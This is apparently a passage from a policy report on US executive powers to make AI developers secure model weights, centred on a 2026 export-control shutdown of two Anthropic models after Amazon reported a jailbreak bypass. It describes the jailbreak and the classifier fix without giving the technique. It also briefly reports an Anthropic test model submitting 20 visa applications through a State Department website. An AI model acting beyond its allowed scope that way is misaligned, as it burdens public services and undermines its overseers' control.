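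On Friday morning Bessent met the White House chief of staff, the national cyber director and other senior officials to decide what to do. They reached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the early afternoon, and he joined three calls. The officials wanted him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei replied that the bypass was narrow and did not unlock the model's full hacking abilities. The officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". A source on Anthropic's side told Herrera and Nolan that the company got a 90-minute deadline and had seen no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a threat.

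The is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

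Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), citing a US official, reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night to say the models would have to come offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. Commerce had used an export restriction to pull the models from the domestic market as well as foreign ones.

The letter came about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, whereas the TSA took 19 days to issue its first pipeline directive in 2021. But the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before the call, and even before Anthropic released Fable, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The order was also unusually easy to obey quickly, because a company can switch off a service in an evening. An order to rebuild the network that holds its weights would take much longer to have any effect, however quickly it was issued.

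### Eighteen days of bargaining

The controls lasted until 30 June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June supporting Anthropic and asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost every day. The company wanted to show it had already dealt with the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

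Lutnick eased the order on 26 June by letting Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so on paper Anthropic's foreign staff could again use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

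On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in his letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The company published a more detailed list of its own:

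- It would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers.

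Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal. Anthropic's commitments are harder to abandon than an ordinary voluntary policy, because breaking them could take its best models offline again. But Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the exact terms remain secret, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments.

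### The disputed motive

The administration publicly attributed the order to the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Another official accused Anthropic of releasing Fable despite knowing a jailbreak was possible, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic responded that the government had explicitly approved the release. Both statements may be true, since Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguards could stop every jailbreak.

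The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. In its later tests, Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code as Fable. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that an administration official argued no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. Anthropic was describing what this bypass had exposed, while the official was worried about what a better one might expose. The government has not published its own tests, so outsiders can't judge whether it found anything worse than Amazon did.

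A second explanation is that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, as Semafor reported on 13 June in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti attributed this to one unnamed person and did not know which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. The next day, Nolan wrote in *Fortune* that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon had discovered, which Semafor had not reported.

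Semafor's source may have been referring to SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. Anthropic had given it access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find flaws in their own software. US officials believed SK Telecom had ties to China, which it denies, and asked Anthropic to end its access. Anthropic did so days before the June order. If this was the suspected access, Anthropic had granted it to a customer and nobody had broken in. But the link is a guess, and Wired's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company regarded SK Telecom's access and Amazon's findings as separate issues.

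Reports of the letter don't settle the question. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by Dawn, 2026). Wired's source said the letter didn't mention China. Both could be right if Lutnick cited only the regulation on military intelligence, which lists the countries it covers, without naming China himself. Either way, a fear that China might obtain a model is weaker than a claim that it already has.

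Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. In February the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by declaring it a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a separate case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither court was ruling on the June order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

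The security concern was probably real. Several agencies took part in the talks, and the government lifted the controls after approving a technical fix, which it would have had little reason to do if it had only wanted to punish Anthropic. Bad relations with the company may still explain why officials chose such a drastic measure within a day, so a theft from a developer that the White House likes and trusts might lead to a gentler response.

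### Two legal grounds and a lawsuit

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the department's export regulations lets it send a company an "is-informed" letter, which says that the company needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries. Such letters are common in the chip trade, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power before.

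One objection was that the order applied to every foreign national in the world, while the rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, including China and Russia. Anthropic needed the same permission to serve a programmer in Canada as one in Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

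The other main objection was that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

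Commerce could answer that, because of distillation, giving someone access to a model amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a good reason to doubt this. The regulations already exempt sharing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, with foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably aren't a controlled release just because someone could use them for distillation.

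The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government's position in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He considered the legal framework "facially plausible" and suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

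Four House members from both parties expressed similar doubts in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before labeling something an emerging technology. They also asked whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard and whether he planned to send their developers similar letters.

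On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion makes software for drafting and managing legal cases and had been building Fable 5 into its products. Some of its developers work from Canada. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*) and that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted. There is no publicly known ruling on whether the order was lawful.

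Commerce would have a stronger case for restricting the export of weights. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. An order that barred a developer from sending weights abroad would avoid the argument about remote access. But it would not stop a thief, who can take the weights without the developer choosing to send them anywhere.

### What the order did about weights

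Neither the June order nor the commitments that Anthropic and Lutnick made public required any particular protection for weights. The order would have made it illegal for Anthropic to give the weights to a foreign engineer without a licence, but American employees could have kept the same access. It did not require the company to limit outgoing traffic, reduce the number of employees with access, watch for intruders or meet any RAND security level.

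The commitment to look for security risks and address them comes closest to a duty, and it is broad enough to include the theft of weights. Its terms are secret, so officials may have asked for more than either side has disclosed. None of the four commitments Anthropic listed mentions weights, and only the promise to work towards a voluntary standard might lead to rules on them. Anthropic tightened its security in 2026, but that work began in April, two months before the order. So although the June letter was fast and binding, it was not an emergency security mandate.

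Turning off a model would make much less sense after a theft. It immediately stops people from jailbreaking a hosted model, but a thief who had copied the weights could keep using them after everyone else lost access. It would also take a defensive tool away from the organisations that most needed it, which may be why Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to operators of critical infrastructure before anyone else.

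Commerce could still use a shutdown, or the threat of one, to force a developer to improve its security. The June talks show how strong that pressure is. Anthropic had just raised money at a $965 billion valuation and was preparing to go public. Within three weeks, it had built a new classifier and promised closer cooperation. But officials wanted a software change that engineers could finish and test in days. Defending weights against a foreign intelligence service takes far longer, and the government would find it hard to keep a leading American model offline for that long. It would probably have to accept a timetable and promises, then find a way to check that the developer was keeping to them.

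The order also applied to only one firm. That makes sense for a flaw in one company's product but works poorly against theft, because a thief who finds one developer better protected can try another. The letter seemed to affect Anthropic's main rival too. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners after a government request, even though a presidential order of 2 June had described cooperation as voluntary. Developers may therefore respond to an order against another company without receiving letters of their own. However, OpenAI limited who could use its model, which costs less than rebuilding its security and is easier for officials to see.

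In October Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Companies list every risk they can think of in IPO filings, so the warning is weak evidence that officials will single Anthropic out again, though it does show that the company now treats the possibility as a business risk.

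The June order could make a future theft harder to discover. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress think tank, warned after the shutdown that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A private warning about a bypass that Anthropic considered minor led to the order, and the company lost the use of its two best models for 18 days. A developer that found signs of stolen weights would have to weigh the help it might get from the NSA or the FBI against the risk that reporting the theft would lead to a similar order.

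## Powers the US executive could use within days or weeks

The TSA could order pipeline operators to improve their defences in May 2021 because Congress had given it an emergency power two decades earlier. After a theft of model weights, officials would look for a similar power in existing law. Several powers work within days, but most let officials forbid a sale, transfer or payment. Hardly any let them tell a private company how to protect files on its own servers.

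### Export controls

The Commerce Department has already used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 against a frontier developer, in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Under the act, the department can require a licence before anyone sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad, or releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. It needs a national security or foreign policy reason, but no declared emergency. It can impose a requirement on everyone by amending its regulations, or on one company by sending an "is-informed" letter. It can also give that notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. A licence requirement normally has no expiry date.

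The Commerce Department once had a rule for model weights. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule sorted countries into tiers for buying AI chips, but it also created the first export classification for weights. The classification covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, except closed models less powerful than the best open model. Developers needed a licence to send covered weights to almost any country, although companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could use an exception. The rule also set security standards for storing the weights in data centres abroad.

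Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department complained that the requirements were burdensome and that the rule offended dozens of countries Biden had put in a lower tier. Those complaints were mainly about chips, but the administration also abandoned the rule's control on model weights.

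The administration could quickly revive the part about weights with a new order, because the text already exists. The order would compel protection only indirectly, through licence conditions. The department could allow a developer to run a model in an overseas data centre, or to give foreign engineers access to the weights, only if the company met a named security standard. Frontier developers recruit researchers from all over the world, so these conditions could put strong pressure on them. But a company that kept its weights in the United States and limited access to citizens and permanent residents would need no licence, so the conditions would not apply to it.

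Export controls are also hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted the 2018 act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge rushed or poorly reasoned decisions. A developer would have to argue that the department had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. That argument would be strongest if the department used export law as a pretext for regulating how developers secure model weights that stay in the United States, since those weights have not been exported.

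### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can declare the emergency and issue the order on the same day. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it earlier by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

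The government might not need to declare a new emergency to act against a foreign thief. President Obama declared one over malicious hacking in April 2015, and his successors kept it in force. The Treasury can use it to freeze the assets of people who hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain.

Using IEEPA to make an American developer improve its security would be much harder. The act lets the president "direct and compel" certain conduct, but only in connection with property that has a foreign interest. Government lawyers could point out that OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and that Anthropic's include GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. But a court would probably not accept that a foreign minority shareholder gives the president power over a company's computer security. The government could more plausibly use IEEPA to ban risky equipment. Under a 2019 order based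 on the act, the Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology from foreign adversaries, and in June 2024 it used that order to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. It could also forbid AI developers to install certain Chinese hardware in their data centres, though that would block only one of the routes open to spies.

IEEPA also has an exemption for information. The president may not use the act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress added the exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994, after the government had seized foreign publications. It does not cover some materials under export controls, or espionage. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of the exemption.

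Weights are a file of numbers, so a developer or a website could argue that they are information too. The exemption wouldn't protect a thief's bank account, because freezing money does not regulate information. It would matter if criminals posted the weights on a foreign website and the president tried to stop Americans from downloading them. The courts may also be reluctant to read the statute broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, although the statute lets the president "regulate" imports.

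### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. The Act's definition of national defence now includes protecting critical infrastructure. A separate section lets the government demand information, and the Commerce Department has long used it for compulsory surveys of defence suppliers.

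Biden relied on that section in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 told the department to require reports from companies developing very large models. The companies had to state who owned and possessed the weights, and which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to report how they protected training runs against sophisticated threats and how their models performed in safety tests. By late January 2024 the department had begun to demand reports. In September it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

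This is the closest any federal measure has come to a binding, industry-wide rule on weight security, but it only required developers to describe whatever protections they had. A developer could have truthfully reported that a foreign intelligence service would get through its defences and still have complied.

After a theft, an administration could send AI companies a new survey within weeks. Officials would at least learn how secure each company was, and they could use the answers to draft a later rule. Opponents of Biden's AI order argued that Congress meant the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to support the act's other functions, not to supervise a new industry. No court ruled on this argument before Trump revoked the order.

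To order AI developers to protect their models, the president would have to rely on his power under the Defense Production Act to allocate services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he finds necessary. He could certainly make suppliers of security hardware serve AI developers first. Telling a developer to cap outgoing traffic or to remove half its staff from the access list would be a new use of the act. An agency could act quickly, since it can issue a temporary regulation without prior comment if it finds urgent and compelling circumstances. The legal obstacle is that the act concerns supply, and the government would be seeking only better security from the company.

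In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened an unusual use of the act against Anthropic in the dispute over military uses of the company's models, but it chose a purchasing measure instead. Most of the act's powers are temporary and Congress has to renew them every few years, so the executive could use them after a theft only if they were in force at the time.

### Directives from CISA

CISA can issue orders that closely resemble the TSA's pipeline directives. An emergency directive responds to a known or reasonably suspected threat and takes effect immediately. On 13 December 2020, the day the SolarWinds campaign became public, CISA told federal agencies to disconnect the affected software by noon the next day. A binding operational directive sets longer-term requirements, such as deadlines for fixing known flaws. Both types of directive can require specific protective measures, and both stay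 in force until CISA closes or replaces them.

CISA's directives bind only civilian federal agencies. The law excludes military and other national security systems, and it gives CISA no authority over private networks. A directive can cover a contractor's computers when the contractor runs them on an agency's behalf. If a contractor hosted a copy of a model for a civilian department, CISA could make demands about that system, but not about the developer's commercial copies.

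After a theft, CISA could tell federal agencies to stop using the developer's products, which would put some commercial pressure on the company, as a purchasing ban would. The limits on CISA's authority are clear, so a court would very likely uphold an order that stayed within them and strike down one that didn't.

### Emergency powers over electricity and communications

Two other statutes give the executive very strong powers over particular industries, and AI data centres depend on both of them.

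The Federal Power Act has had an emergency section for attacks on the grid since December 2015. The president must first identify in writing a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack that threatens critical electricity equipment. The energy secretary can then order protective measures without notice or a hearing. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it for further 15-day periods while the emergency continues.

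The energy secretary's authority extends to users of critical grid equipment as well as its owners and operators, so it might cover a large data centre. Any order must protect the reliability of the grid. The secretary could tell a data centre to disconnect from the power supply if hackers were manipulating its demand, but could not use this authority to protect a model's weights, because copying them would not make the grid less reliable.

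Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over or close radio facilities if he proclaims that there is a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. He can do the same to wire facilities, which would include the cables into a data centre, but only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. The power over wires ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and the government must pay the owners fair compensation.

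A president could in theory cut a data centre's connections while a thief was still copying the weights. The developer could do the same within minutes, and once the copy was complete, disconnecting the data centre would only cut off the developer's customers. The government would also have to persuade a judge that the theft amounted to a threat of war and that a data centre was a communications facility. At most, the two statutes could serve as models for Congress if it wrote a law granting power over model weights.

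### Federal purchasing and the supply chain designation

The government can ask for almost anything in a contract. An agency that buys a model could require background checks, limits on outgoing traffic or an independent test of the developer's defences. Congress has already told the Defense Department to prepare security terms for AI suppliers. Agencies can put new terms into their next contracts within weeks, but changing an existing contract usually requires the supplier's agreement, unless the contract lets the government make changes alone.

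The Pentagon now buys from most of the industry. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Losing such a deal would embarrass a developer but not ruin it. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for companies of that size. A developer that found the terms too burdensome to apply across its whole business could offer the government a separate, well-guarded copy of its model and leave the rest of its business unchanged.

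The government's harsher power as a buyer is to exclude a supplier. The defence secretary can keep a company out of contracts for national security systems if he finds a supply chain risk, which the law defines as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. He must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. A 2018 law gives agencies across the government a similar power. The company normally has 30 days to respond, but an agency can act before then if national security urgently requires it.

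Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked these powers on 27 February 2026, in the same dispute with Anthropic. He announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The laws are narrower than his announcement. They cover only what the government buys and what goes into those purchases. The dispute was about terms of use, and nobody had accused Anthropic of letting an adversary into its models.

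Anthropic sued in two courts in March because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures that month, and she and the appeals court later reached opposite conclusions. So the executive can lose when a judge finds that it wanted to punish a company, but win on the same facts under a closely related law.

A designation would suit a theft better than it suited that dispute, because a foreign intelligence service that broke into a developer's network might have tampered with the models as well as copied them, which is the danger the law describes. The designation would still not require the company to do anything. Officials could offer to lift it in exchange for better security, but until then their own agencies would lose access to the model even though the thief could still use it.

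### The June executive order and the unpublished framework

The administration's main policy on powerful models is *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Its opening section commits the government to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its operative sections deal mostly with federal networks, software flaws and the prosecution of people who use AI for hacking.

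The order told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this by testing the model's hacking skills against a classified threshold. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order places cybersecurity and insider-risk conditions on the government's access to the model, but sets no conditions for how the developer guards its own copy.

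Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some officials pushed for a mandatory review framework, but that David Sacks secured the voluntary version and the shorter window. The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them.

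That disclaimer would be a weak defence for a company resisting a security mandate. It covers only one section of the order and concerns permission to build and release models, not the storage of weights. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department's June letter did not contradict the disclaimer, at least on paper. A president can also replace his own order within a day. The disclaimer is therefore better evidence of this White House's preferences before any theft than of its powers after one.

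In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for thieves.

Officials went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August. The benchmarking and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House still decided to give the details only to participating companies, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The framework exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights,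 but officials were considering including them, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

The White House drew criticism for not publishing its framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A coalition wrote in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed the text while it worked on its own rules. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system.

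Nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework includes a request that developers protect their weights. The order did not require officials to include one, and a private agreement to share models before release can work without it. If the framework contains a security standard, officials could use it as a draft for emergency rules after a theft. Otherwise, they would have to start from companies' own policies and RAND's security levels.

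National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a companion document that Trump signed on 5 June, is more directly relevant. It directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could mean sharing information, joint testing and technical support. Help from the NSA could improve a developer's security more than many rules would. But it comes with no power to require changes, so a company can accept a briefing and postpone expensive security improvements.

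### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It provides for four layers of protection, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026): controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

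In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force to follow up the accord (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its members are officials who keep their ordinary jobs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC.

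The task force's first public act sounded like a mandate. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The next day, the task force announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Its leaders wrote, "This notification and remediation process is not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

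The statement cites no statute and names no penalty. It refers to a "critical national security obligation" and to the memorandum of understanding the companies signed. A president cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. The Supreme Court settled this in 1952, when it blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A developer that ignored the task force's demand would take a political risk but would not obviously break the law.

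The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael took on building a system through which developers would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A theft of weights would surely count as a breach, so this system could help officials learn of one sooner, if the developer noticed it and chose to report it.

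In December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

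No regulator issued the deadline, so it depends on the companies' agreement and on the task force's standing with the president. If a company has hired nobody by 1 January, Ferguson's agency, the FTC, might be able to sue it for breaking its promise. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers and has brought cases over broken promises about data security. It would have to show that the promise misled customers, and a case would take months or years.

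The commitments do not mention model weights or theft. An auditor could reasonably count protecting the weights as a technical safety control, because most other safeguards would not apply to a stolen copy. But each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, so it could also limit the audit to how its models behave. Amazon and Microsoft, which run data centres that store other companies' models, are not among the six signatories. An audit limited to a developer's own offices would miss many of the machines a spy might attack.

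### Whether any agency has a power like the TSA's

No federal agency has a clear power to order AI developers to adopt a specific protection by a specific date, as the TSA can with pipeline operators.

The Commerce Department can act as fast, but only to control transfers of weights or technology to foreigners. The energy secretary can order protective measures, but only for the electric grid. CISA can issue security directives much like the ones AI developers would need, but only to federal civilian agencies. An agency could try to use the Defense Production Act to impose a temporary regulation on all AI developers, though this would be the boldest reading of the act in decades. A president might well try it just after a foreign state stole a leading model.

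A licence condition is the best counterexample. If Commerce controlled the release of model weights to foreign nationals and licensed only companies that met SL4, RAND's level for withstanding most state hackers, developers would have to meet that standard to employ foreign researchers on their best models. Nearly every large developer would therefore have a strong reason to comply. But Commerce would first have to write a new control, because it abandoned its only control on model weights in 2025.

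An order with a weak legal basis could still work for a while. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours, and the department withdrew it before a court could rule. Lawsuits take weeks at least, and few companies want to defy the government during a national security scare. A few weeks of obedience might be enough for a measure such as cutting the number of employees with access to the weights. But an order to rebuild a company's defences has to survive court challenges and a change of administration. The FCC's ruling after Salt Typhoon and the EPA's water memo both rested on stretched readings of old laws, and neither lasted a year.

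### How far informal pressure goes

The US government has secured a lot of cooperation from AI developers without ordering it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Sources at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating, and Axios added that the companies needed a partnership with the government "to avoid more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). In June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models too, and Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). By December Meta had joined five other companies in promising to hire an auditor.

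The June order against Anthropic made the threat behind these requests credible. Developers don't know what would provoke another order, which probably makes them more careful than a published rule would. They also want things from the government, including contracts, access to electricity for their data centres and action against Chinese copying of their models.

After a theft, the most likely first step would be a White House meeting, possibly within a day or two. The six companies would promise to take a list of security measures, and officials would signal that they had an export letter ready for any company that refused. For simple measures, this could work as well as a TSA directive. The companies might prefer it because they could help write the list.

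It would work less well for expensive measures. Officials can see whether a company has delayed a release or switched off a model, but they can't see from outside whether it has isolated the servers that hold its weights. A developer in a close race therefore has a strong incentive to take the visible measures first. The reviews reported in December 2026 rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 after half a year of close contact with the NSA and the Commerce Department. Six months is a short time to rebuild security, and both companies were working on it. But the public agreements from that period call for access, tests, reports and audits, and none specifies a level of protection for the weights.

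Informal pressure depends on who is in office and whom they favor. It works on companies that want something from the White House. It leaves no text for a court or Congress to examine, and developers can drop their promises once attention fades. Under this report's definition, informal demands are not a mandate until someone writes them into a regulation, licence or contract.

### The powers compared

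The TSA's pipeline power appears in the last row for comparison.

| Power | What triggers it and who acts | Speed | Can it compel protection of weights? | How long it lasts | Main weakness in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | National security finding by the Commerce Department | Days | Only as a condition of a licence | Until withdrawn | Weights that stay with Americans at home are not exports |
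| IEEPA | Emergency with a foreign source, declared by the president | Same day | No, apart from bans on risky foreign equipment | One year, renewable | Needs a foreign interest in property, exempts information |
| Defense Production Act, reports | Need for information to administer the act, usually through Commerce | Weeks | No, only reports about it | As long as the act and the order are in force | Congress may not have meant it for supervising AI |
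| Defense Production Act, orders | National defence need found by the president | Days to weeks | Possibly, but untested | As above | The act is about supply, not a company's own security |
| CISA directives | Threat to civilian federal systems, CISA acts | Hours | Only on systems run by or for those agencies | Until closed or replaced | No authority over private networks |
| Grid emergency orders | Emergency identified by the president, energy secretary acts | Hours to days | No | 15 days, renewable | Must protect the grid |
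| Communications Act | War or threat of war for wire networks, president acts | Days | No, only closure or takeover | Up to six months after the threat ends | A theft may not be a threat of war |
| Purchasing terms | An agency's decision as a customer | Weeks for new contracts | Yes, for suppliers that accept | Length of the contract | Weak if used as punishment |
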